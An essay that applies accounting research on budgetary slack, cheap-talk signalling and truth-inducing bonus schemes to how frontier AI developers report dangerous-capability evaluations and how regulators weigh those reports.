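# Budgetary slack and honest reporting of frontier AI capability evaluations

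## Capability reports, padded numbers and regulator trust

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Legislators and regulators read these publications closely because few people outside a company can check what its newest model can do. Many of the published results are deliberately cautious. A company may treat a model as dangerous when it only suspects that it is, or report a score as a minimum. Accountants have for decades studied a similar habit within firms, which they call budgetary slack. Their work offers one way to study whether cautious reporting makes regulators trust an AI developer less.

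### Tests, thresholds and reports

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially in areas where ability could cause serious harm. Biological weapons are the usual example. When Anthropic evaluated its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. This example comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research group that also tests models.

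Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task on the first try may pass if it reasons in writing before answering, or if the testers keep the best of many attempts. Weak elicitation can only make a model look less able than it is. Anthropic (2026), in the public history of its safety policy, admits that some tests from the policy's first year lacked such basic techniques, though it thought the risk of a large understatement was low.

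A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a High model, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

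Developers use proxies to test for such a threshold, because a direct test would mean giving a novice the model and seeing whether they made a weapon. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI decides in advance which scores may indicate that a model has crossed the threshold, adds evidence from experts and outside testers, and then reaches a "holistic judgment". That last step gives the company most of its room to favour one conclusion over another.

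A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Names and formats vary. OpenAI, for example, publishes much of its evidence in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Anthropic publishes a redacted version. Outsiders supply some of the evidence in developers' reports. The British government's AI Security Institute and the firm Apollo Research contributed tests to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes four outside groups working on site.

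Regulators now read verdicts that companies once wrote for their own purposes. Other developers, academics and company staff read them too, but regulators matter most here. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company policies of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### The manager's missing twenty units

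A sales manager expects to sell 100 units next year, but when her superior asks for a target, she proposes 80. The difference of 20 is budgetary slack, the gap between what a manager expects to achieve and the easier target the manager proposes. If her bonus depends on beating the target, the slack makes her almost certain to get it. Her superior plans production for 80 because he knows less about her customers than she does. This is information asymmetry, in which the reporter knows something relevant that the reader cannot check.

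Now suppose she writes that she expects 100 but would commit only to 80. The target is the same, and her superior is no worse off. The 100 is her best estimate, meaning her central judgement with no allowance for the consequences of being wrong. The difference of 20 is now a safety margin, a stated allowance that the reader can remove. When she reported only 80, the difference was padding, because she moved the number away from her best estimate without saying by how much. Padding can also raise a number, as when a manager asks for more money than she expects to spend.

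In AI reporting, the developer corresponds to the manager, the regulator to the superior, and the reported capability to the budget. As with a budget, a low figure benefits the reporter, because a model below a threshold needs fewer safeguards and can go on sale sooner. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". More disclosure can narrow this deficit but probably not close it, because testing an unreleased model takes specialised technical expertise. The accounting study *Do Perceptions of Fairness Mitigate Managers' Use of Budgetary Slack* (2004) observes that private information is often unavoidable in jobs that need such expertise.

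Kolt and colleagues also list reasons for a developer to withhold information: damage to its reputation, legal liability, and the fear that rivals will not disclose as much. They add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage a company from testing rigorously. This problem has no good counterpart in budgeting, because the sales manager can hardly help knowing her customers. A developer can keep its best estimate low, and report it honestly, by not testing very hard. The slack is then in the elicitation, so an auditor who compared the report with the company's private beliefs would find nothing wrong.

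### Where the comparison breaks

No one pays AI developers a bonus based on how a model's measured ability compares with a target. A developer that shades its numbers gains indirectly, by avoiding a launch delay or the need to build a safeguard, so findings about how people respond to bonus formulas apply only loosely. The regulator also has less power over the report than a superior has over a budget. A superior can send back a padded budget, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders decide whether the assessment is good enough to proceed.

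At the end of the budget year, the superior counts 97 sales and learns something about his manager, but a model's true capability may never be observed. Further tests can reveal more ability than earlier ones did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that a model the company had thought might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks did meet it. A regulator may therefore sometimes catch a developer that understated danger. It will rarely catch one that overstated danger, because failing to find an ability does not show that it is absent, and good safeguards prevent the attacks that would settle the matter.

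Mistakes can also do more harm here than in a budget. Twenty units of slack might mean lost sales or an idle machine, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Stakes this high plainly justify some caution, but it matters where in the process the caution is added. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of size H that otherwise happens with probability p. A regulator who weighs costs against expected harm should require the safeguards whenever p × H is greater than C, or equivalently, whenever p is greater than C/H. If the harm is 100 times as costly as the safeguards, a probability above 1% is enough.

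A regulator that acts on small probabilities has already built caution into its low threshold. A developer who believes the probability is 0.5% but reports 2% to be safe adds caution a second time, and the regulator cannot tell. This is a fair argument for reporting best estimates and safety margins separately, though it assumes that the regulator acts on small probabilities. If the regulator would accept any risk that looked less likely than not, a padded number might lead to a better decision.

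### Who gains from each direction

Understating capability has the simpler motive of avoiding obligations. A developer can do it without making a false statement, by choosing easier proxies, stopping testing early, or resolving a doubtful case in its own favour.

People may overstate risk out of ordinary prudence, because they would rather build an unnecessary safeguard than omit a necessary one. Overstatement may also serve as publicity, since calling a model dangerously capable implies that it is capable. Or it may help a company lobby for regulation that it wants or whose cost it wants its rivals to bear. Evidence for the lobbying motive is thin. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that competitors pose anyway, it does commit to describing in the risk report what it did to "encourage appropriate regulatory action". A risk report can therefore include advocacy, but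 this does not show that anyone inflated a number for political effect.

Overstatement also burdens a company, because declaring a threshold crossed obliges it to apply the safeguards that go with it. This makes the cynical reading less likely, though the burden is smaller if the safeguards were ready anyway.

### Four things called "conservative"

People in the field use "conservative" for several practices that affect readers differently. OpenAI describes three of them in one paragraph on acceptable risk. It treats a single round of testing as a "lower-bound" on ability, applies "appropriate safety margins", and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The differences are clear in the case of a developer whose best estimate is a 10% chance that its model has crossed a threshold.

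| Practice | What the developer publishes | Effect on apparent danger | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed safety margin | "10%, and we plan as if it were 30%" | Overstates it by a known amount, which the reader can remove | Developer and regulator |
| Undisclosed padding | "30%", or "3%" | Overstates it at 30%, understates it at 3% | The developer, unless the regulator is too lax |
| One-sided bound | "At least this capable", or "we cannot rule it out" | "At least" understates it and "cannot rule out" overstates it, for a reader who takes either as an estimate | The developer, who is hard to prove wrong |
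| Verdict beside the threshold | "Not crossed", or "crossed" | Understates it just below the line, overstates it just above | Below, a developer avoiding obligations; above, public safety or the developer's publicity |

A margin counts as a safety margin only if the reader is told its size, and the word "appropriate" doesn't give one. Stating the size can be hard even for a willing developer. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to leave room for a model to grow before it became dangerous. Anthropic later conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough prediction, so a margin stated as a number can still be partly guesswork.

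A one-sided bound is often the most honest result an evaluator can publish. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show the model has reached it. However, "we cannot rule it out" is true whether the probability is 2% or 60%, and a regulator might want to respond very differently in the two cases.

Verdicts also lose information because a threshold has only two sides. A model with a 2% chance of having crossed it and a model with a 45% chance may both get the verdict "not crossed". The developer can restore some of that information in the surrounding text. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research. The most useful part for a regulator was its added statement that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments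 "more subjective than we would like".

### What it means for a regulator to trust a report

Regulator trust here means the weight a regulator gives a company's report when making a decision, which is distinct from general goodwill towards the company. An official may like a company's staff but ignore their numbers, or distrust the company's motives but still rely on its test results because nobody else has any.

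A standard piece of statistics shows how padding could reduce this weight. Suppose the regulator starts with a rough opinion of a model's ability, and V is the variance of that opinion, a measure of how unsure it is. Let E be the variance that ordinary test error adds to the developer's report, and B the variance that padding adds. The regulator corrects the report for the average amount of padding and then gives it the weight

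w = V / (V + E + B)

where 1 means adopting the corrected figure outright and 0 means ignoring it. With V = 4, E = 1 and no padding, the weight is 0.8. If the developer always pads by the same known amount, B is still zero and the weight is still 0.8: a superior who knows that his manager hides exactly 20 units just adds them back. If the padding varies unpredictably, so that B = 5, the weight falls to 0.4.

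On this account, a consistent bias does little harm once readers have learned it, but an erratic one does a lot. Learning the bias requires a record of reports and outcomes, which AI regulators mostly lack. The formula also assumes that padding is unrelated to the true value. A developer that pads only when a model is close to a threshold would do the most damage in the cases where the regulator's decision depends on the report.

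Outside review is one possible substitute for a track record. Anthropic wants its external reviewers' judgements to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own staff, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. It calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work.

It is unknown whether real regulators discount AI reports in a similar way. No published study seems to have given them padded and unpadded versions of the same report and compared their decisions. The evidence is indirect and comes from budgeting and bonus schemes, weather warnings, chemical and nuclear regulation, and a few recent episodes in AI where the reports are public. The budgeting experiments have an advantage over the other sources because the experimenter knows the true figure and can measure the padding exactly.

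## Budgeting experiments on how much people pad

In a typical budgeting experiment, a student plays a manager who needs money for a project. The experimenter tells the manager what the project will cost, and the manager then asks for a budget and keeps whatever the project doesn't use. Whoever provides the money never learns the true cost, so a manager who cares only about money should ask for the maximum. Many people ask for less, and researchers treat their restraint as a measure of honesty.

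### A cost only the manager knows

Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, used a typical version of the experiment. The project cost between 4,000 and 6,000 lira, an experimental currency. The manager could request any amount from the true cost up to 6,000, and a fictitious headquarters always paid it. Managers who kept all the slack earned 83 cents for every 100 lira of it. If the true cost was 4,800, they earned only their base pay of $8.33 by requesting that amount, and about $10 more by requesting the maximum.

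The researchers scored each report like this:

honesty = 1 − (reported cost − true cost) / (6,000 − true cost)

A truthful report scores 1 and a maximal one scores 0. If the true cost is 4,800, a request for 5,400 scores 0.5 because the manager has taken half of the available slack.

Church and colleagues borrowed this score from Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser, whose 2001 paper *Honesty in managerial reporting* became a model for later work. Evans and colleagues found that managers often requested much less than the maximum, even though headquarters approved every request and each lira they didn't request reduced their own pay by a lira. They concluded that people value both honesty and money, and trade one off against the other.

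In an older design, participants report how much they can produce instead of what production costs, and a low figure gives them an easier target to beat. This is closer to the position of an AI developer who benefits from a low capability reading. Young used the design in 1985 to study risk aversion and private information, and his participants also did not act purely out of self-interest. A risk-averse person who is unsure of their own output may set a low target to protect against a bad day, without wishing to deceive anybody. The cost experiments remove this motive by telling the manager the exact cost. They isolate dishonesty well, but they reveal little about padding that comes from caution, which is probably common in AI reporting.

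People also show restraint outside budgeting. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, an analysis of 90 experiments from economics, psychology and sociology, concludes that people "lie surprisingly little" when lying would pay. Some of this restraint may come from wanting to look honest. In *Honest Lies*, an experiment in which participants reported their own dice rolls, 95% of them gave up money to appear honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once they had made themselves look honest, they cheated as much as they could. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The effect of information systems on honesty in managerial reporting*, proposed that managers also weigh the benefits of appearing honest when they report a budget. If so, a moderate number is weak evidence that the reporter is honest, because a careful padder would also choose one.

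### When the superior can refuse

Real superiors can usually reject a budget. *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) tested whether subordinates remain honest when the superior has this power. It also varied the wording of the request. Some subordinates had to state the project's cost, and could lie about it. Others, with the same money at stake, offered the superior a share of the profit, which involved no factual claim. Any difference in slack between the two wordings should therefore come from people's reluctance to make a false statement.

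Stating a cost led to less slack when the subordinate had the final word, but made no difference when the superior could reject the budget. Answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggested that subordinates who faced possible rejection saw the budget as a negotiation rather than an ethical dilemma. If so, giving a regulator more power might not make reports more candid.

Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, suspected a different cause. In the earlier experiment, subordinates knew what their superior earned, so they may have been thinking about a fair split. Douthit and Stevens repeated the experiment but hid this information from half of the subordinates. The project brought in 200 experimental dollars and cost anything from 0 to 200. If the superior approved the budget, the subordinate kept the reported cost minus the true cost, and the superior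 received 200 minus the reported cost. If the superior rejected it, neither earned anything from the project. Participants played 20 rounds, with a new partner each time, and were paid for one round chosen at random.

When the superior's pay was hidden, subordinates who offered a share of the profit took 61% of the available slack, compared with 41% for those who had to state a cost. When her pay was disclosed, the figures were 56% and 49%, a difference that was only marginally significant. In a second experiment, the superior also chose the subordinate's salary, and stating a cost again reduced slack, from 66% to 51%.

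Each condition had only 15 subordinates, but the effect appeared in both experiments. Subordinates can evidently stay honest even when a superior has a veto, at least when they aren't thinking about who gets what. The finding also suggests that, if AI staff resemble these students, a regulator would get less padding by requiring developers to state an estimate, such as "our best estimate is 10%", than by having them announce which safeguards they will apply. This is because an estimate is a statement that can be false, while announcing safeguards is closer to making an offer.

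### What makes people pad more or less

Slack in a company usually benefits others besides the person who writes the report. Church and colleagues paired each manager with an assistant who had no say in the budget. When managers kept all the slack, their average honesty score was 0.19. When they split it equally with the assistant, the score fell to 0.10, even though the researchers had adjusted the exchange rate so that padding paid the manager just as much. Whether the assistant could see the true cost had no effect. Nearly all the managers who shared the slack assumed their assistant wanted a padded budget.

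A follow-up experiment tested this assumption by asking the assistants how much the manager should inflate the budget and passing some of their answers on. Managers whose assistant wanted an honest report scored 0.62, while those whose assistant favoured inflation scored 0.23, about the same as the 0.25 of managers who received no message. This difference is large for a non-binding message from a stranger. It suggests that people excuse padding as a favour to others unless those others say they don't want it.

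Evaluators at AI developers have similar excuses for shading results in either direction. One who shades a result downwards may be helping colleagues meet a launch date. One who shades it upwards may believe that this protects the public, which is a better excuse than extra money for an assistant. On this evidence, good intentions do not guarantee accurate results and may make it easier to distort them. Applying this to padding meant to protect the public is a guess, however, because everyone in the experiment was padding for money.

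Maruszewska and Nowak (2025), in *The effect of stakeholder type and non-monetary incentive*, questioned 267 professionals with accounting experience in Poland. Each read a scenario about a company whose accurate budget fell short of what it had promised to its parent company, its investors or its production workers. An amended budget understated costs to hide the shortfall. About half the participants also read that they were waiting for an approved pay rise and wanted nobody to object to their work.

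Participants rated their willingness to accept the amended budget from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes). Ratings were typically about 2.8 when participants stood to get the pay rise and 2.5 when they didn't. The incentive explained about 3% of the variation, and which group the company would be pleasing made no significant difference. More than half of the participants called the amendment unethical. The question was hypothetical and no money was at stake, so the answers probably understate what people would do under pressure. Still, as in the student experiments, a modest personal interest made a false budget more acceptable.

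Reputation also restrains padding. Stevens linked it to lower slack in a 2002 experiment in which participants reported their productive capacity. But reputation deters only lies that others might discover. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) studied repeated dealings in which the other side could detect some lies afterwards but not others. When reputation was at stake, people switched from detectable lies to deniable ones and did not become more honest overall. Weak elicitation would be easier for an AI developer to deny than a false test score, so a developer with a reputation to protect might report its scores accurately but elicit capabilities weakly.

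Honesty reminders are cheaper than penalties and may work about as well. Yuen's *Can honesty reminders reduce budgetary slack?* found that reminders reduced slack and were marginally more effective than penalties, especially when padding paid more. The result calls for some caution because Yuen drew on a theory by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, who reported in 2008 that people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments. A large replication across many laboratories, published in 2018, did not reproduce that effect.

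*Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* tested how bonus incentives, peers' honesty and audit effectiveness affect truthful reporting. Participants reported less truthfully when bonus incentives were stronger. Honest peers made them more truthful, though less so when the incentives were strong. The audit's effectiveness had no significant influence, which gives some reason to doubt that outside review alone would fix the problem.

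### How consistent the findings are

Managers in these experiments faced almost the same decision, yet the share of the available slack that they took varied widely.

| Experiment | Situation | Share of available slack taken |
|---|---|---|
| Church and colleagues | Manager keeps all the slack | 81% |
| Church and colleagues | Manager splits it with an assistant | 90% |
| Church and colleagues | Manager splits it, and knows the assistant wants honesty | 38% |
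| Douthit and Stevens | Subordinate offers a profit share, superior's pay hidden | 61% |
| Douthit and Stevens | Subordinate states a cost, superior's pay hidden | 41% |

Padding may have varied across the experiments partly because Church and colleagues had nobody play headquarters, so padding took no money from another participant. In the experiment by Douthit and Stevens, it took money from another student. A regulator, or the public it serves, is probably more like the absent headquarters than like a fellow student.

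Results also vary across the wider literature. Studies published in leading accounting and business ethics journals up to early 2018 agree that private information tends to increase slack, but how much depends on the company's information systems and on how much subordinates participate in setting the budget. Participation can either create or reduce slack. Concern for fairness, concern for reputation and social norms all reduce it, as do pay schemes that reward accurate forecasts, which have a separate literature.

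Ethical concern is the exception, as it does not reduce slack in the same body of work, whereas Douthit and Stevens found less slack whenever a request required a statement of fact. Perhaps the situation matters more than the person, since people may forget their professed principles in a negotiation, and even someone who professes none may balk at writing down a false number. Rankin and colleagues also objected to treating slack as a direct measure of dishonesty, because it partly reflects people's views about a fair division of the money.

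### What superiors do about it

Experimenters have paid much more attention to the person who pads a budget than to the superior who reads it. In many designs the superior is fictitious or has to approve every budget. Where a real participant plays the superior, she can usually only accept or reject the budget. She doesn't state what she thinks the true cost is, so nobody can calculate how much she discounted the reported cost.

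In Douthit and Stevens's experiments, superiors rejected between 18% and 34% of budgets, depending on the condition. Rejecting a budget usually meant giving up some profit, even when the project was badly padded. When superiors also set salaries, the estimated odds of rejection were about 2.4 times as high for a budget that came with a stated cost as for an equally generous one that came as a profit share. Douthit and Stevens took this as a sign that superiors will pay to enforce honesty.

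The superiors never learned the true cost, however, so they were punishing only suspected padding. They could not tell a subordinate whose project really cost 180 from one who had padded a cost of 90 to 180. Padding can therefore harm honest reporters, and the same could happen in AI. If some developers shade their numbers, a regulator may also distrust an accurate but convenient report from another developer.

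Tighter control also has drawbacks. In *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*, Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill (2026) set up firms with an owner, a manager and an employee. The employee's project earned 4,000 lira and cost between 2,000 and 4,000. In some firms the manager, who had a rough idea of the cost, set a cap in advance. If the employee requested more than the cap, the employee received nothing for the project.

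Under the cap, employees' honesty rose from 51% to 65% in a laboratory and from 49% to 72% when participants worked from home. But the owner's average income from these projects fell from 520 to 370 lira in the laboratory and from 506 to 400 at home, because the cap stopped some projects that would have made money even with padding. A regulator that refused every report it suspected might likewise make worse decisions even if reports became more honest.

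The closest thing to a measurement of trust comes from a neighbouring field, research on earnings management. In *Earnings Management and Managerial Honesty*, Gibson, Sohn and colleagues (2020) had participants choose between investments in two laboratory experiments. Participants thought a chief executive was more committed to honesty if the executive had accepted a personal cost to avoid manipulating earnings. *Investing in Managerial Honesty*, another version of the work, reports that when one executive seemed more honest than the other by one standard deviation, the difference in their promised returns mattered 40% less to the investment decision.

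So readers consider a reporter's past conduct when they use the reporter's numbers, and a sacrifice makes honesty more believable. But these readers were investors comparing two executives. A regulator can't choose a different developer instead, and must decide about the one reporting to it.

### Why a motive to pad loses information

Padding can do damage even if it deceives nobody. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in their 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an informed person sends a message to a decision-maker who knows that the sender's interests differ slightly from her own. She cannot check the message, and no message carries a direct penalty for the sender.

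Suppose a model's dangerous capability is a number between 0 and 1, and that every value is equally likely before the report. The developer knows the value exactly. The regulator wants safeguards to match it. The developer wants them to match a value 0.05 lower, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the value the regulator acts on and the value that side wants.

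The regulator cannot rely on exact numbers. If it believed them, a developer with a capability of 0.60 would report 0.55. The regulator would anticipate this and add 0.05 back, so the developer would report 0.50, and so on, with no stopping point. Vague messages are more credible because moving to a lower one changes the regulator's belief by more than the developer wants.

The widths of these ranges are set by the requirement that a developer exactly on the border between two ranges be indifferent between them, since otherwise it would misreport. A regulator who learns only that the capability lies in some range acts on the midpoint, so the developer's preferred value, 0.05 below the border, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range must therefore be four times the bias, or 0.2, wider than the range above it.

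Three ranges fit on the scale. If the top one has width L, the widths are L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4. They add up to 1 when L is 0.133. A fourth range would not fit, because the extra widths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The developer can therefore credibly send at most three messages:

- "low", for a capability from 0 to 0.53
- "middle", from 0.53 to 0.87
- "high", from 0.87 to 1

A developer whose model is at 0.60 wants the regulator to believe 0.55. If it reports "middle", she acts on 0.70, which is 0.15 higher than it wants. If it reports "low", she acts on 0.27, which is 0.28 lower than it wants. So it truthfully reports "middle". But "low" now covers more than half of the scale, so the regulator cannot distinguish a harmless model from one in the middle of the range.

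Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13, more than twice the bias that caused it. The developer's average loss is also higher, at about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact true values. In this model, a developer would gain from letting outsiders verify its numbers, even though it could no longer shade them.

The loss grows quickly with the bias:

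| Bias towards lower readings | Most messages that remain credible | Range covered by "low" | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

At a bias of 0.25, the report is worthless to the regulator. A developer that wants to overstate danger produces the reverse pattern. With an upward bias of 0.05, "high" covers everything above 0.47, and finer distinctions remain only among the least capable models. Constant warnings blur the cases where a regulator most needs detail, a problem weather forecasters know as false alarms.

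The model assumes that people lose nothing by lying, but the budgeting experiments show that many people will give up money to avoid making a false statement. Regulators can also check parts of a report and penalise false ones. Real reports should therefore carry more information than the model's three words. The model still explains why a reader who has caught nobody lying may be right to treat a precise number as a vague one.

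### Can the reader subtract the padding?

A regulator could correct for padding if its size were constant and known, as the sales manager's superior could add back her 20 units. Padding may settle at a steady level in practice, if people dislike large lies more than small ones or if a company follows a fixed internal rule. But if regulators already knew that rule, the company would reveal nothing new by publishing it, and once the rule was public, the padding would be an ordinary safety margin.

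Readers rarely know how much padding a figure contains. In the experiment by Douthit and Stevens, subordinates who stated a cost while the superior's pay was hidden took 41% of the available slack on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Even a superior who knew both figures could hardly narrow down the true cost behind a single request. If a subordinate requests 140 out of a possible 200, the true cost is about 98 if the subordinate took the average share of slack, about 130 if the share was one standard deviation below average, and about 17 if it was one standard deviation above.

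An average from one setting may also be wrong for another. A message about an assistant's wishes reduced the share of slack that managers took from about three-quarters to 38%, and headquarters would have seen only the requested budget. Similarly, a regulator who reads a capability score is unlikely to know what the evaluators' colleagues hoped for.

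## Bonus schemes designed to make honest forecasts pay

A superior who can't correct for the padding in a forecast can try to make padding unprofitable. A truth-inducing scheme is a payment rule under which the reporter earns most, on average, by reporting honestly. The best-known one comes from the Soviet Union, where planners had struggled for years with factories that hid how much they could produce.

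### Targets that factories kept low

Planners set each factory a target and paid a bonus for reaching it, so the factory's manager had the same reason to aim low as the sales manager who proposed 80. The planners could send experts to estimate the factory's true capacity, but this was expensive, and the two sides still argued over the estimates.

Paying for output alone, with no targets, would have removed this motive to lie. But planners needed the forecasts, as the economist Martin Weitzman explained in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). If a factory delivers fewer parts than it promised, the factories that use them stop. If it delivers more, the extra parts are nearly worthless because nobody planned to use them.

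A compulsory reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its own target. Planners first suggested a target and a bonus. The manager could then pick a higher or lower target, and the bonus rose or fell accordingly. After production, the planners increased the bonus if output exceeded the chosen target and reduced it if output fell short.

### The arithmetic of the bonus

In a simplified version, the manager earns *b* for every unit she forecasts. She also earns *a* for every unit the factory produces above the forecast and loses *c* for every unit below it. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, and she knows the factory will produce 100 units.

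| Forecast | Earned for the forecast | Surplus or shortfall | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

If she forecasts 80, she earns 1 instead of 2 on each of the last 20 units. If she forecasts 120, she earns 2 for each of the 20 missing units but pays back 3 for each. Either forecast costs her 20.

The scheme works only if a < b < c. If a were larger than b, she would do best to forecast nothing and present all her output as a surplus. If c were smaller than b, she could profit by promising units she would never make. Official Soviet guidelines put a at least 30% below b, and c at least 30% above b.

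Real managers don't know their output in advance. Suppose the manager considers raising her forecast by one unit. This earns her b for certain. If output then exceeds the forecast, she loses a, because one unit fewer counts as surplus. If output falls short, she loses c, because the shortfall is one unit larger. Let q be the probability of a shortfall. Raising the forecast pays as long as

b > a(1 − q) + cq

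and she stops when the two sides are equal, which happens at

q = (b − a) / (c − a)

Her best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that an uncertain quantity falls below with a given probability. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, q is 1/2 and she forecasts the median. If the planners raised c to 5, q would fall to 1/4, and she would forecast a level she had a 75% chance of reaching.

Planners can thus choose how cautious the forecast will be. Weitzman suggested basing the rates on real costs and benefits: b should reflect the value of a unit promised in advance, a should reflect the value of a unit produced beyond the forecast, and c should reflect the damage done when a promised unit isn't delivered. If many factories depend on a raw material, c should be high, which makes the forecast lower. Anyone who knows the rates also knows how cautious the forecast is, so an AI report would describe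 that caution as a safety margin, not padding.

However, the forecast reveals only one point in the range of outputs the manager thinks possible. Suppose one factory is equally likely to produce 90, 100 or 110 units, and another is equally likely to produce 40, 100 or 110. Both managers forecast 100, so the planners don't learn that the second factory might produce only 40.

### Scoring ranges and probabilities

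Planners who want to know more can ask for more than one number. This is easier to see if the bonus is written in a different but equivalent way:

bonus = b × output − (b − a) × units above the forecast − (c − b) × units below the forecast

The first term rewards production and does not depend on the forecast. The other two reduce the manager's bonus when her forecast is wrong. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, she earns 2 per unit produced and loses 1 per unit of forecast error, whether the forecast was too high or too low.

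The charge for error is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score when she states what she believes. Different charges elicit different quantiles. Planners can elicit the 90% quantile, the value that output has a 90% chance of staying below, by charging 9 for each unit by which output exceeds the stated figure and 1 for each unit by which it falls short. Swapping the charges elicits the 10% quantile. Output should fall between the two figures 80% of the time.

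Under these charges, the forecaster pays the width of her range plus ten times the distance by which the result misses it. If she gives a range of 90 to 110 and the result is 115, she pays 20 for the width and 50 for the miss, or 70 in total. A range of 70 to 130 would have cost her 60. A very wide range is unlikely to miss, but its width charge is high, so a forecaster cannot do well just by being vague.

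Probabilities need a different formula. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950, now called the Brier score. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose again that a developer's best estimate is a 10% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and that somebody will later find out whether it has.

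| Stated probability | Penalty if crossed | Penalty if not crossed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.130 |

The honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Reporting a different number adds the square of its distance from what the developer actually believes, so small distortions add little to the penalty. A developer that believes the figure is 10% but reports 3% raises its expected penalty by only about 0.005. This matters little if the developer has no other interest in the number, but AI developers usually do.

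### What happened when people tried it

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) tested the Soviet formula on students who set their own production targets, comparing it with pay that rewards slack. The Soviet formula led to significantly less slack when the superior didn't know what the subordinate could do, but about the same amount when she did. An informed superior and a pay rule that rewards honesty therefore seem to be partial substitutes, so a regulator that could test models itself would have less need to pay for honest forecasts.

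*Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) reported a larger effect. In the experiment, 104 accounting students used a simple code to turn numbers into letters over five three-minute production periods. Half earned $1.35 per period plus 5 cents for every unit above their own budget, so a budget of zero paid best. The other half earned 10 cents for each unit budgeted and 5 cents for each unit above budget, and lost 15 cents for each unit below it. These rates have the same 1:2:3 ratio as the example above. In the last period, slack was 41.1% of expected production in the first group and 3.6% in the second.

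The comparison makes the Soviet formula look a little better than it is, because the alternative scheme gave students a reason to promise nothing. The task also involved little luck, so students could predict their own output well by the fifth period.

The formula works less well when output depends partly on luck, because many people dislike risk. Suppose a factory will produce 80, 100 or 120 units with equal probability. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, a forecast of 100 earns 140, 200 or 220, an average of about 187. A forecast of 80 earns 160, 180 or 200, an average of 180. A cautious manager may forecast 80, giving up about 7 on average to raise her lowest possible bonus from 140 to 160.

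Weitzman had predicted that risk aversion would lower forecasts in this way, and Waller confirmed it in 1988. In Waller's experiment, switching people to the truth-inducing scheme significantly reduced slack only if they were indifferent to risk (Stevens 2002, *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*). Planners could in principle correct for risk aversion by changing the rates, but they would have to measure it first. Otherwise they would still have to guess how much caution had lowered a forecast.

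Scoring rules for probabilities have the same weakness. Under Brier's formula, a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability closer to 50% than it believes, because at 50% the penalty is the same whatever happens. A risk-averse developer that put the chance of a dangerous capability at 10% might therefore report 20% to the regulator, overstating the danger for reasons unrelated to publicity or lobbying.

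### The ratchet

Planners also used factories' past output to set later targets. A manager who did well one year could expect a harder target the next, so she had a reason to hold output back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1979) analysed it as a trade-off between a reward now and more ambitious targets later.

Even when a scheme rewards honesty within a single year, a manager can gain over several years by concealing what she can produce. At the rates in the example, an unexpected extra unit earns her 1 this year. If planners respond by raising next year's suggested target by one unit without changing the bonus attached to it, she loses b, which is 2, and she loses another 2 in every later year in which the suggested target stays higher.

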